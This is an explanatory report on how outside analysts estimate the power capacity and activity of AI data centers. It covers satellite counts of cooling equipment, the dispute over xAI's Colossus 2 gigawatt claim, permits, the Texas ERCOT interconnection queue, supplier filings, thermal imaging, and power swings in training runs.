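An air-cooled condenser can look much like a cooling tower from above, because both have large fans. But a cooling tower evaporates water, which carries away a lot of heat. An air-cooled condenser only blows air past hot pipes or coils, so it needs more fans to remove the same amount of heat. The cooling tower formula overestimated how much heat each fan at Fairwater removed, because it assumed evaporation that wasn't happening.

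The error was easy to spot because the formula's figure was absurd for a building of that size, but a figure twice the true value might have gone unnoticed. Colossus 2 also uses large arrays of air-cooled condensers, so the problem isn't limited to Fairwater. Drone images can help, and Epoch AI sometimes uses them to identify the exact type of cooling equipment.

Epoch AI's model doesn't cover the cooling system in Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI therefore can't use the model to check the IT power listed for even a site as large as New Carlisle, and has to rely on other evidence, such as permits.

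Floor area offers another way to estimate power, and it works even when the fans are hidden. *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024) filled in missing power capacities for American data centers using a machine learning model trained on data centers whose capacity was known. The model's inputs included total floor area, local climate and whether the building was a hyperscale facility. Floor area was by far the most important, with a weight of 0.76, followed by the hyperscale category at 0.11. The model explained about 77% of the variation in power capacity between data centers (R-squared of 0.77).

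*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) applies a similar method to hyperscale sites only. It uses aerial and satellite images to confirm that a building is a hyperscale data center rather than to count its cooling units.

An R-squared of 0.77 can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's factor of 1.4, because a model can explain most of the difference between small and large data centers and still be far off for a particular one. The bigger problem is that AI racks draw much more power than ordinary ones, so a formula fitted mostly to ordinary data centers would probably give much too low a figure for an AI site. Colossus 2 began as a warehouse of about one million square feet, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues thought that twice that area might be enough for more than a gigawatt because the racks are so dense. The amount of cooling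 equipment, by contrast, has to increase with the power of the racks. Floor area is probably most useful for catching impossible results, as at Fairwater, and for rough estimates of buildings like Amazon's.

### The dispute over Colossus 2

The cooling model was publicly tested in January 2026. On January 17, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 was operational, called it the world's first gigawatt training cluster, and said it would be upgraded to 1.5 GW in April. News outlets repeated the claim. Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world* reported the next day that xAI had passed the 1 GW threshold, with no sign that anyone had checked.

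On January 19, Epoch AI disputed the claim that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026), a copy of a Tom's Hardware article, reports that satellite images showed only about 350 MW of cooling capacity. Epoch AI concluded that the site couldn't run 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs at full power, even in winter, when colder air lets the same equipment cool more chips. It expected the site to reach 1 GW in May.

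The gap between 350 MW and 1 GW was too large for the model's known errors to explain. If the true cooling capacity were twice the estimate, the most that the product specifications allow, the site would have had 700 MW of cooling. With an overhead of 1.1 and a peak PUE of 1.4, that corresponds to about 890 MW of facility power. This is still less than a gigawatt, even though facility power is the measure that gives the highest figure for a data center. The original estimate of 350 MW corresponds to only about 445 MW of facility power.

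Epoch AI's finding didn't rule out that Musk had installed 550,000 GPUs without being able to run them all at once. Images of the cooling equipment couldn't show how many GPUs were inside.

SpaceX's later S-1 filing made this defense very hard to maintain. Even after the expansion it described, the minimum total was about 440,000 processors, fewer than the 550,000 in dispute in January. A company also has much stronger reasons to be accurate in a regulatory filing than its chief executive has in a social media post.

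Epoch AI has since matched the figures in the filing to what it saw in the images:

| Date | What Epoch AI reports about the site | IT power listed |
|---|---|---|
| September 8, 2025 | 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for about 200 MW | Not yet operating |
| October 19, 2025 | Batteries and gas turbines connected; first cluster running | 239 MW |
| January 13, 2026 | First array of condensers almost complete, two more apparently under construction | 239 MW |
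| April 6, 2026 | First array running, second about half complete; second cluster running | 490 MW |
| June 15, 2026 | Enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power | 946 MW |

By this estimate, the site had 239 MW of IT power when Musk made his announcement, even less than its 350 MW of cooling would have allowed. In early April, when he had promised 1.5 GW, it had 490 MW of IT power, or roughly 690 MW of facility power.

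The dates in the table are less certain than the amounts. SpaceX provided the size of each cluster, but Epoch AI inferred which image belonged to which cluster from the cooling equipment and Musk's earlier posts. The filing therefore supports Epoch AI's conclusion that the site was far below a gigawatt in January but doesn't prove that exactly 239 MW was running.

The early chiller counts are a better test of the method because two groups made them before the filing was available. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted 119 chillers on August 22, 2025, and estimated that they could support roughly 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors. Epoch AI counted 121 about two weeks later. SpaceX's filing later confirmed the processor figure for the first cluster. The power estimate of 200 MW was a little below the 239 MW of IT power that Epoch AI later derived from the filing, although xAI may have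 added more chillers before the cluster started.

By June the site was near a gigawatt. Epoch AI estimated about 850 MW of IT power from the cooling equipment and about 900 MW from the turbines, both below the 946 MW that Epoch AI lists for the site. The turbines are a useful independent check because the site had no grid power. In mid-May, Cleanview estimated that about 59 turbines could generate roughly 1.3 GW in total.

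The listed figure depends on Epoch AI reading "compute power" in SpaceX's filing as server power. If SpaceX meant all the IT equipment, the total would be only 830 MW, and the visible cooling and turbines would both be enough. Epoch AI has reasons for its reading, including the amount of power per processor, but the two readings differ by only 14%, and the cooling model isn't accurate enough to distinguish them.

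The model's estimates are even less certain when analysts use it to predict growth. In August 2026, Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would have 1,531 MW of IT power by late February 2027. It expected xAI to finish the cooling arrays under construction and add three more, for a total of about 1,390 MW of cooling. Mobile coolers would have to make up the rest. The forecast therefore relied on equipment that nobody had yet seen at the site.

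### Can satellite images measure power at all?

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz raised doubts about satellite images in late 2024, and the cooling model can address only the one about power.

The Federation of American Scientists says images support broad estimates of capacity. It considers Epoch AI's model rigorous and innovative, but calls current methods of estimating energy use "broad and exploratory" and wants analysts to check them against other sources.

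This reply only partly contradicts Heim and Pilz, because power capacity and power consumption are different. The cooling equipment limits how much power a site can use for computing. A site that is idle for half the day has the same chillers as one that runs continuously, and an analyst usually can't tell the two sites apart by looking at the fans in an overhead image. The Federation of American Scientists likewise recommends treating the results as approximations of capacity, not measurements of energy use. Heim and Pilz were therefore right that power consumption is hard to see, but they seem to have been too pessimistic if they also meant capacity.

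Capacity estimates based on cooling equipment can expose large errors in a claim, but not small ones. Within two days of the Colossus 2 announcement, analysts used the model to reject a claim that was wrong by a factor of two or more. To settle a dispute over 10 or 20%, they would need a chip count, a permit or access to the site. Many of the questions outsiders ask need only a rough estimate, such as whether a rival has built a data center of 100 MW or 1 GW.

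A capacity estimate also covers all the computers in a building, whether or not they run AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that checking limits on AI development by a data center's total power draw would be ineffective if the data center also ran other power-hungry work. One rule it considers would require countries to keep AI chips in separate data centers, so that inspectors could attribute all of a building's power to AI.

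## Reading permits, grid filings and on-site power plants

Companies have to file a lot of paperwork before they can build and power a large data center. Some of these records give megawatts directly, and some appear long before there is any cooling equipment to count. But most describe what a company hopes or is permitted to do, which can differ greatly from what it builds.

| Record | Who produces it | What an observer can learn | When it usually appears | How it can mislead |
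|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air permit | The site's owner applies to a state or local regulator | Number and size of generators and gas turbines | Before installation | The company may install more, fewer or different machines |
| Building permit | The developer applies to a city or county | Address, number and size of buildings | Before construction | Later phases may never follow |
| Water permit | The owner applies to a local or state authority | Water use, sometimes the type of cooling | Before operation | Low water use doesn't mean low power |
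| Tax-abatement agreement | The developer and a local government sign it | Scale of the project, name of the developer | Often before construction | The developer may oversell the project |
| Utility statement | The utility | Power requested and delivered | From the first request onward | It leaves out power made on site |
| Interconnection request | The developer applies to a utility or grid operator | Megawatts wanted, and by when | Often years ahead | Many requests are duplicates or speculation |
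| Supplier's financial filing | A listed company reports to investors | Equipment orders, sometimes the customer | Months or years before delivery | It covers one supplier and may not name the site |

### What permits contain

Data centers normally need an air permit because their diesel backup generators pollute the air. Gas turbines need one too. The permit documents list each backup generator and its capacity, so an analyst can add up the site's backup power. An application may also contain blueprints, the address, the owner's name and the number of planned buildings. Local governments typically publish many of these documents in online databases, according to Epoch AI.

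A tax-abatement agreement, in which a local government gives up some of a project's taxes to attract it, can provide details that the permits lack. Epoch AI cites one for Goodnight, a data center that belongs to the developer Crusoe. A developer has to describe its project to get the tax break, but it has a reason to make the project sound large.

Epoch AI considers permits one of the most reliable guides to a site's future, but companies change their plans after they file. For example, Microsoft paused construction on the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025. An analyst with only the permits for such a site wouldn't know that work had stopped.

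### Why backup generators no longer show the load

Adding up the capacity of the backup generators used to be a decent way to estimate a data center's power. Owners often bought enough generators to run the whole site at its peak, because users such as banks and hospitals can't let their systems go down in a power cut. Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is now sometimes much lower than peak power, and that this is increasingly true of the largest AI data centers.

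Developers may back up only the cooling, the network and the servers that customers depend on, probably because some AI work tolerates interruptions. They save copies of a model at intervals during training, so after a power cut they lose only the work done since the last copy. Generators for a whole gigawatt would be expensive and would stand idle nearly all the time. Some sites also have batteries or gas turbines that can supply part of the backup power.

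Texas Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law on large electricity users, requires applicants to disclose on-site backup generation if it can serve at least half of the facility's demand, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*. Because that threshold is below full demand, the law seems to account for sites that back up only part of their load.

Suppose an air permit lists 100 generators of 3 MW each. Under the old assumption that generators back up the full load, the site would draw about 300 MW at its peak. If the owner backs up only half of the load, the peak would be about 600 MW. The generator total is therefore more useful as a rough lower limit, and even that could be too high if the owner buys many spare generators or never installs some of those on the permit.

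### The queue in Texas

An interconnection request is an application to connect a new load or power plant to the grid. Grid operators keep these requests in a queue. The best-known queue is that of the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main grid. In July, ERCOT's chief executive told state senators that about 474 GW of large loads were seeking connection, of which about 90% were data centers (Vegas 2026, *ERCOT Update*). The grid's record peak demand, set a week earlier, was 91 GW.

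ERCOT's large load queue grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. By late March 2026 it had reached about 410 GW, according to ERCOT's *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* (2026).

Some of this growth probably came from a rule change. ERCOT was preparing to study requests in large groups instead of one at a time, and it received 198 new requests in the first quarter of 2026 as the change approached. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) mentions 137 recent submissions for a total of about 140 GW by 2036, which is more power than the Texas grid has ever supplied at once.

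Developers have good reasons to request more power than they need. A developer that hasn't chosen a site can apply at several and later drop all but one. Two developers competing for the same tenant may each request the full amount of power the tenant wants. Senate Bill 6 is meant to expose duplicates by requiring applicants to disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas, but it wouldn't reveal a company's requests in other states, such as Ohio or Virginia.

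Holding a place is also cheap compared with building a data center. To enter Batch Zero, ERCOT's first group study, most applicants had to post financial security of $50,000 per megawatt by July 24, 2026, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections*. Epoch AI estimates that a data center typically costs about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power to build and fill with chips. The security for a gigawatt is $50 million, less than 0.2% of that cost. This may deter someone with no money and no land, but it is unlikely to deter a large company that wants the option to build.

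ERCOT divides the queue into stages, which are much more informative than the total. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* gives the figures for April 2026, when the queue stood at 445.8 GW:

| Stage | GW | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Planning requirements met | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to energize, not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
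| Observed energized | 5.9 | 1.3% |

Energizing a site means switching on its grid connection. Almost three quarters of the requested power was still too early in the process for ERCOT to begin a review.

### How much of the queue developers will build

The 1.3% in the last row isn't a completion rate, because most of these projects haven't had time to finish. About half of the 474 GW entered the queue in 2026, and large data centers usually take about two years or more to build.

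The queue at the end of 2024, which held 63 GW, is a fairer starting point. By April 2026, ERCOT had approved about 9 GW of large loads to energize, counting all approvals to date. So at most 14% of the 2024 queue had permission to switch on by then, and the true share is probably lower, because some of the 9 GW must have been approved before 2025.

In September 2026, ERCOT conditionally classed 66.4 GW as base load and 127.9 GW as studied load, and it excluded 302.2 GW from Batch Zero, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Base-load projects in effect keep the capacity that earlier studies gave them, as ERCOT (2026) explains, while the others must wait for the new study. Base load makes up about 13% of the total, or 39% with studied load added.

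These three amounts sum to 496.5 GW, more than the 474 GW in the queue as of June, so the two totals evidently differ in date or scope. The project counts are even harder to reconcile, because the three groups contain only 735 projects, while news reports put more than 1,800 in the queue.

A project in the base-load group may still never be built. *Data Centers Can Lower Your Electric Bill*, from the advocacy group Life:Powered, cites estimates by the real estate firm Cushman & Wakefield that Texas has about 3.4 GW of data centers operating, 4.7 GW under construction and nearly 29 GW planned. The capacity operating or under construction equals about 2% of the data center requests in the queue, and adding the planned capacity brings it to about 9%.

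Judging by these percentages, developers are very unlikely to build most of the 474 GW in the next several years, although none of the percentages is itself a forecast. Thomas Gleeson, the state's top utility regulator, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here." New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW* reports that senior grid officials gave a similar warning in May.

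Even energized sites may use much less power than they are permitted to. ERCOT had approved 9,042 MW to energize by March 2026, but the sites' individual peaks in a single month added up to only 3,883 MW. The document dates that month to March 2025, which may be a misprint for 2026. If the date is correct, the comparison is unfair because the approvals are a year newer than the consumption. ERCOT's figure of 5.9 GW for energized load in April is higher because it uses each site's all-time peak. The totals include cryptocurrency mines, so they don't measure AI data centers alone.

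### What grid operators keep confidential

Outsiders can learn a lot from the queue about Texas as a whole, but almost nothing about a particular site. ERCOT merges any category with fewer than five customers to protect their data. For Batch Zero, it also asks a sample of applicants for equipment orders, land agreements, construction contracts and agreements with the companies that will use the site. Outside trackers could answer many of their questions with those documents, but ERCOT collects them for its own checks.

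In a state audit, few developers have been willing to give up this secrecy. ERCOT sent them more than 250 questions about subjects such as water, energy and tax breaks, and 95% of the projects responded. It then asked to publish individual projects' answers. By December 3, 2026, only six of more than 400 had indicated that they would agree, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). In response, ERCOT offered to publish a site's county instead of its exact coordinates. It plans to release willing developers' answers in January, and state regulators won't name the projects that refused.

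### State and federal rules

The audit began on August 3, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered a review of data centers seeking to connect to the grid. The same day, ERCOT paused Batch Zero and stopped giving data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more approval to energize. On September 21, Abbott halted state environmental permits for data centers. The permits resumed by November 16, but National Law Review found no public sign by November 28 that ERCOT had lifted its pause. Because of these orders, a drop in Texas permits or new connections that autumn wouldn't necessarily mean that demand had fallen.

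The grid pause didn't apply to data centers that generate their own power and don't need the grid, or to those in parts of Texas outside ERCOT's territory, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026). These sites don't have to appear in ERCOT's queue. The queue can therefore miss some of the data centers that developers are most likely to finish soon, even when it overstates demand for grid power.

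Future contracts may make demand figures more reliable. In November, staff at the Texas utility regulator proposed a standard agreement for large loads that would base a customer's minimum bill on its contracted peak demand. Customers would then pay for power they reserved but didn't use, so contracted demand should be closer to their plans than requested demand. The agreement would also require data on energy and water use, though the data might not be made public. Texas policy could soon change again, since Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a moratorium on data centers.

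Federal rules are less settled. On June 18, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power transmission, ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large loads or propose new ones. ERCOT isn't among the six. Holland & Knight's *FERC Advances New Oversight Framework For Large Loads And Co-Located Generation* notes that FERC didn't adopt one national set of terms. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that FERC stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted.

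In its order, FERC asks MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, for clearer procedures for applications and studies, and for protection against passing costs to other customers, according to Mondaq's *FERC Directs Midcontinent Independent System Operator To Revise Tariff*. Such rules could discourage speculative requests, but they wouldn't create a public register of each data center's power use.

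PJM, which runs the grid from the mid-Atlantic coast to parts of the Midwest, proposed to cut power at times to large loads that came without matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan in October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

FERC has also told PJM to offer new kinds of service to data centers connected to a power plant, if they agree to limit what they draw from the grid, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026). If such a site has 500 MW of demand and contracts for 200 MW from the grid, an observer who sees only the contract will underestimate the site's demand by 60%.

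### Power for Colossus 1

xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis shows how images and utility notices can complement each other. In July 2024, the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), marked two substations on a Google Earth image. One was an existing 8 MW substation to the northeast, and the other was a planned 150 MW substation to the northwest. An image from October 2025 also shows a third substation to the southeast, about as large as the northwestern one. The Federation of American Scientists inferred from its size that it too could supply about 150 MW.

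An MLGW notice from May 2025 supports this. xAI was receiving 150 MW, with 8 MW from the old substation and 142 MW from the new one. It had requested another 150 MW, for which MLGW was building a substation. The inference was about right, but it wasn't a blind test because the notice was already public. The Federation of American Scientists takes the difference between 142 and 150 MW as a sign that images can't give exact figures. But 8 and 142 add up to exactly the 150 MW that xAI had first requested, so 142 MW may be xAI's allotment rather than the substation's capacity.

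Utility statements can also show whether an announced expansion has led to a real request for power. In December 2024, an xAI executive announced an expansion to 1 million GPUs. A month later, MLGW's chief executive told the city council that xAI had given no formal details. Mathews (2025), in *Memphis warns it may not be able to power Elon Musk’s lofty*, reports that the utility was still working on the first 150 MW and reviewing the second, and that its chief executive said it was uncertain "when or if" the second would come online.

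The gas turbines at the site were harder to track because the permitted number was at first far too low and later slightly too high. xAI's permits covered only 15 of the 35 turbines in the aerial photographs from spring 2025. By July, the company had approval for 15 permanent turbines, but the image from October shows only 12.

Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* estimates that the remaining 12 turbines can generate about 198 MW. Its analysts believe from satellite images that the third substation is finished, which would bring the grid supply to 300 MW and the total to about 500 MW. Epoch AI's estimate of 340 MW of IT power corresponds to about 476 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4, which is close to Cleanview's total. Cleanview also counts 119 large Tesla batteries at the site, but these don't add to the total because they only store electricity that the grid or the turbines supply.

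### A power plant in another state

Colossus 2 is much harder to track through permits. In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues could see neither a substation nor turbines on the site. The Greater Memphis Chamber had correctly said in May that there would be no turbines in Memphis. xAI had instead bought a former power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and was bringing the electricity over by power line. A search of Tennessee's air permits would have missed the main power source of one of the world's largest AI data centers.

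A search of Mississippi's permits would also have been misleading. In March 2026, the state approved 41 permanent generators with a total capacity of about 1.2 GW, but xAI had installed none of them by mid-May. The permitted capacity was close to the site's actual 1.3 GW, but that power came from mobile turbines, which the state exempts from permits for up to a year because they sit on trailers. Environmental lawyers dispute that exemption.

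Nobody had an up-to-date public count. Groups that sued xAI in April believed there were 33 turbines, the state regulator then confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in the May images. The counts differ partly because xAI was still adding turbines that spring. As the lawsuit shows, even highly motivated observers can fall far behind when a company adds equipment without a permit for each machine.

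### What Solaris told its investors

Most of the early evidence about the size of Colossus 2's power supply came from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a supplier that rents out gas turbines. Solaris has to report to investors because its shares trade on the New York Stock Exchange.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues worked out from Solaris's investor material that xAI accounted for 67% of the company's 1,700 MW order book, or about 1,140 MW. Around 240 MW of this was at Colossus 1. The other 900 MW would belong to a joint venture owned 50.1% by Solaris and 49.9% by xAI. The venture had already spent $112 million on equipment in the second quarter of 2025.

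At that time, satellite images showed cooling for only about 200 MW at Colossus 2. The orders revealed that xAI was planning for close to a gigawatt, well before anyone could count the cooling equipment for it. They were also stronger evidence than an interconnection request, because another company was spending money to fill them.

The dates were less useful. Solaris expected to have more than 1.1 GW running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027, but Southaven had about 1.3 GW a year before that. Solaris was only one of xAI's turbine suppliers. SpaceX's S-1 filing later disclosed an agreement to buy mobile turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion, and other turbine purchases worth $925 million through 2029. One supplier's order book can therefore support a minimum estimate of what a customer is planning, but the total may be much higher.

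This method depends on a supplier that is publicly listed and has one dominant customer. If Solaris had rented its turbines to twenty data centers in equal shares, its filings would have shown that the industry was growing but not which data centers were growing.

### Six estimates for Abilene

At the Stargate site in Abilene, analysts can check several kinds of records against each other. Crusoe, the developer, gave the site's power capacity and number of GPUs in a 2024 company report. Images show the substations, gas turbines and air-cooled chillers. The cooling estimate is therefore only one of several sources behind Epoch AI's six estimates, which range from 139 to 190 MW per building.

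The highest value is 1.37 times the lowest, which is close for this kind of work, but the sources don't all measure the same thing. A substation's size indicates how much power the site can take from the grid, while a chip count gives IT power, which the analyst has to convert to the site's total power. Gas turbines may add to the grid supply or only replace it during an outage, and if they only replace it, adding the two together is wrong.

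Epoch AI's choice of 147 MW is well below the midpoint of the range, which is about 165 MW. The difference adds up to roughly 140 MW across the site's eight buildings, as much as a fairly large data center uses. The choice is reasonable because a direct report deserves more weight than a model with wide error bars, but another careful analyst might have chosen 155 MW. The six sources also may not all be independent. An estimate based on chip counts, for example, may depend on the same company disclosures as a reported power figure.

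Few sites have this many sources. Some local governments in the United States don't publish permits online, and the rules vary even more between countries. Without permits, analysts can still count the chillers and measure the substations already built, but they lose the generator lists, the blueprints and often the owner's name. Missing permits hurt forecasts most. If construction hasn't started, a forecast of the site's power depends mostly on what the company chooses to announce.

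## Telling whether a site is running

Chillers, substations and permits indicate a data center's capacity but not its load, the power it draws at a given moment. A building with enough cooling for 300 MW could be drawing almost nothing because the chips haven't arrived, 30 MW while engineers test the first racks, or 210 MW in normal operation.

Epoch AI treats newly installed cooling equipment as a rough guide to how much power a site is using. This works if the owner fills the racks soon after the cooling goes in. At Abilene it would have overstated power use for a while, because Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete well before they were running.

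The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images better for tracking construction than for tracking later activity. A building site changes over a wide area, while a finished data center hardly changes. Parked cars suggest that staff are probably there, but staff also visit halls that aren't yet in service. Construction work doesn't mean that a site is idle either, since owners often expand or upgrade a data center while it runs.

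### Moving fans and drone video

An ordinary satellite image can sometimes show that cooling fans are turning. Many satellites record red, green and blue light a fraction of a second apart. The three colors line up on a still object such as a roof, but a turning fan blade appears in a slightly different place in each color, which leaves colored patches on the fan.

In a note dated August 18, 2026, Epoch AI classified Building 5 at Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia as operational because the structure was complete and some of the cooling tower fans showed colored motion artifacts. Building 6, in the same part of the site, was still under construction.

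Moving fans are better evidence that a site is running than a finished roof is, but engineers also run fans while testing a building, before the servers do any useful work. If image artifacts show only some of the fans moving, the building could be partly full, some towers could be spares, or the weather could be mild. A site with motionless fans may still be running, because a cooling tower can release some heat without them on a cold day. Epoch AI gives no error rate for this method.

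Epoch AI also sometimes uses video and thermal images from drones to judge whether a site is running. A video can show fans turning for several minutes, but someone has to fly the drone nearby, which is much easier in Tennessee than in Inner Mongolia.

### What a thermal image records

Every surface gives off more infrared radiation as it gets warmer. A thermal sensor records this radiation, and software converts it into an estimated temperature. The conversion depends on the air between the surface and the satellite, and on the surface material, because bare metal radiates less than a painted surface at the same temperature. *HeatMat* (2026), which simulates how building materials heat a city, compared its results for a district of Detroit with an image from the American satellite program Landsat. The warm and cool areas matched well, but the absolute temperatures were offset from each other.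 *HeatMat* suggests that the Landsat image lacked corrections for the sensor, the atmosphere and the surface material.

Landsat's thermal pixels are 100 meters wide, and *HeatMat* gives 16 days as the time between images. SatVu's HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, has pixels 3.5 meters wide, so more than 800 of them fit inside one Landsat pixel.

Suppose a chiller covers 30 square meters and is 20°C warmer than the ground around it. It fills only 0.3% of a Landsat pixel and raises the pixel's average temperature by about 0.06°C, too little to notice. At a resolution of 3.5 meters, the same chiller covers the area of two or three pixels and should stand out. An analyst could then compare one row of chillers with another, or a new building with an older one that is known to be running.

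In 2025, SatVu released a thermal image of a cryptocurrency-mining site in the United States. Activity at a mine is easier to judge than at an AI data center, because miners tend to run nearly all their machines when mining is profitable and switch them off when it isn't. At an AI site, the harder problem is telling a half-full building from a full one.

To estimate a site's power use from a thermal image, an analyst would need to convert heat into megawatts. Epoch AI publishes the errors of its cooling model, but its methodology gives neither a formula nor an error estimate for thermal images. The conversion is difficult because chillers and cooling towers are designed to put heat into the air, while the sensor mostly detects radiation from surfaces. A surface at an ordinary outdoor temperature radiates roughly 6 more watts per square meter for each degree Celsius it warms. If a 100 MW site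 had 10,000 square meters of equipment that was 10°C warmer than its surroundings, the extra radiation would be about 0.6 MW, or less than 1% of the heat. The rest would leave as warm air or water vapor, and a small change in wind could alter the surface temperature without any change in load.

A convincing test would compare thermal images with meter readings from the same hour at several sites. Until someone publishes such a test, thermal images are better evidence that equipment is on than of how much power it uses.

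Gas turbines are easier to judge than chillers because their exhaust is hundreds of degrees hotter than the air. A sharp thermal image should show which exhaust stacks are hot, while an ordinary photograph shows only how many turbines are there. Cleanview counted about 59 turbines at Colossus 2, with a total capacity of roughly 1.3 GW, or about 22 MW each. If an image showed 40 of them running, they could produce at most about 880 MW. The site's load could be lower, since turbines often run below full power, or briefly higher if batteries were also supplying power. Cold turbines would reveal very little at a site with a grid connection, because it could be running on grid power.

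### Do data centers warm the land around them?

Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues (2026), in *The data heat island effect*, claimed that satellites can detect the effect of data centers on land temperature for kilometers around. If they were right, even coarse thermal images would show when a data center started running.

They used NASA measurements of land surface temperature from 2004 to 2024, reconstructed on a grid of 500-meter pixels. They took the locations of more than 11,000 data centers and kept the 8,472 outside dense urban areas, to reduce the influence of other human activity. After further cleaning, they had 6,733 data points. For each site they calculated

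temperature increase = average temperature in a given month − average temperature over the k months before

For the main result, they compared temperatures in the months around a data center's opening with those in the five years before it. The average increase was 2.07°C, with a range of 0.3°C to 9.1°C. They reported an average increase of 1°C up to 4.5 km away and some effect up to 10 km away. About 340 million people live within 10 km.

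The study calls its sites "AI hyperscalers", but its list includes thousands of data centers going back to 2004, so most of them must be ordinary ones. It also has no comparison group of other new buildings. As the Uptime Institute points out, the study attributes the warming to waste heat only implicitly. Fortune (2026) noted that the work had not been peer reviewed, but wrote that people could feel the heat islands about 6.2 miles away, even though the study measured the temperature of the ground and roofs, not the air.

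The blogger Andy Masley argues that the study measured changes in land cover. A roof or parking lot in the sun can easily be 20°C hotter than grass, so replacing 10% of the grass in a 500-meter pixel with buildings and pavement raises the pixel's average temperature by 2°C. Replacing 45% raises it by 9°C, the largest increase in the study. A warehouse would have the same effect. New roads, power equipment and other buildings nearby could explain why the warming seemed to reach so far.

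Masley also calculated how much waste heat could contribute. The study's graph shows an increase of about 1.5°C at 1.6 km from a data center. A circle with that radius has an area of about 8 million square meters, so a 100 MW data center releases

100,000,000 W / 8,000,000 m² = 12.5 W/m²

Ground in a light breeze loses at least 10 more watts per square meter for each degree it warms. To stay 1.5°C warmer, it would need at least 15 W/m² of extra heat, more than the data center could supply even if all its heat went into the ground. Masley estimates that only 2–5% of the heat goes into the ground, which would warm it by 0.02–0.05°C.

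This rules out waste heat as the main cause of the warming at a typical data center, which is much smaller than 100 MW. On the same assumptions, a gigawatt campus would warm the ground by 0.2–0.5°C, which is no longer negligible but far below the study's average.

Land-cover change doesn't easily explain the timing of the warming in the study's graph, where the temperature jumps in the month when the data center opens and then stays flat. Construction takes much longer than a month, so it should warm the site gradually before the opening. Masley first thought that roofs and parking lots might be built last, but he withdrew the point about roofs after people who know architecture objected, and he calls the graph a mystery. He also suspects that the opening dates are unreliable, but one of his readers pointed out that wrong dates should make the jump look more gradual. Waste heat doesn't explain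 the jump either, because owners usually fill a data center with servers over months or years. Something in the data processing may have caused it, and the obvious next step is to repeat the analysis with warehouses as a comparison group.

A site that is warmer than it was as a field may simply have a building on it now, so anyone who uses thermal images to detect activity could mistake an idle building for a running one. Comparing a finished building before and after its supposed start, or with an empty building of the same design, is much safer. Night images also help because the sun isn't heating the roofs, although concrete stays warm for hours after sunset.

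One Masley reader ran a similar check on Google's data center in Mayes County, Oklahoma, which the reader said was inside a former drinks factory. Because the building was already there, the site's land cover had changed less. The reader saw no change in NASA's temperature data. An informal check by an anonymous reader is weak evidence, but it is closer to the right comparison than the study's.

### Why training makes power use swing

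Electricity use is a more direct sign of activity than heat, and its pattern might also show what kind of work the chips are doing. In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025) explain the pattern using measurements from a large training run. They worked at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, so they had data that outsiders lack.

A large training run repeats the same steps thousands of times:

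1. Each GPU processes its own share of a small batch of training data and calculates how the model should change.
2. The GPUs exchange and combine their results.
3. Every GPU updates its copy of the model, and the next round begins.

No GPU can start the next round of calculations until all of them have finished exchanging results. A GPU draws close to its maximum power while calculating, but its power can fall almost to the idle level while it waits during the exchange. Tens of thousands of GPUs do this together, so the whole site's power rises and falls. Saving a copy of the model causes a similar but less frequent drop.

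*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives figures that show how large the swing can be. An H100 draws 700 W at full power and about 100 W when idle, and its power supply is about 90% efficient, so the swing that reaches the grid is

(700 W − 100 W) / 0.90 ≈ 667 W per GPU

If 100,000 H100s change their power draw in step, the total swings by 66.7 MW. This is close to a worst case for that number of GPUs, because it assumes that every GPU drops all the way to idle and that nothing smooths the swing.

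Choukse and colleagues measured power swings mostly between 0.2 and 3 Hz, or from one cycle every five seconds to three per second. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) reports that GPUs typically spend 55–80% of each cycle calculating. According to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), power can change by tens to hundreds of megawatts per second when a job starts, saves its progress or recovers from a fault.

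Inference should not produce the same rhythm across a site, because customers send requests at different times and separate groups of chips answer them independently. Short-term changes in power therefore partly cancel out. Total power should follow demand, rising during working hours and falling at night. An operator can weaken that daily pattern by serving several continents or by giving idle chips other work.

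### What grid operators have measured

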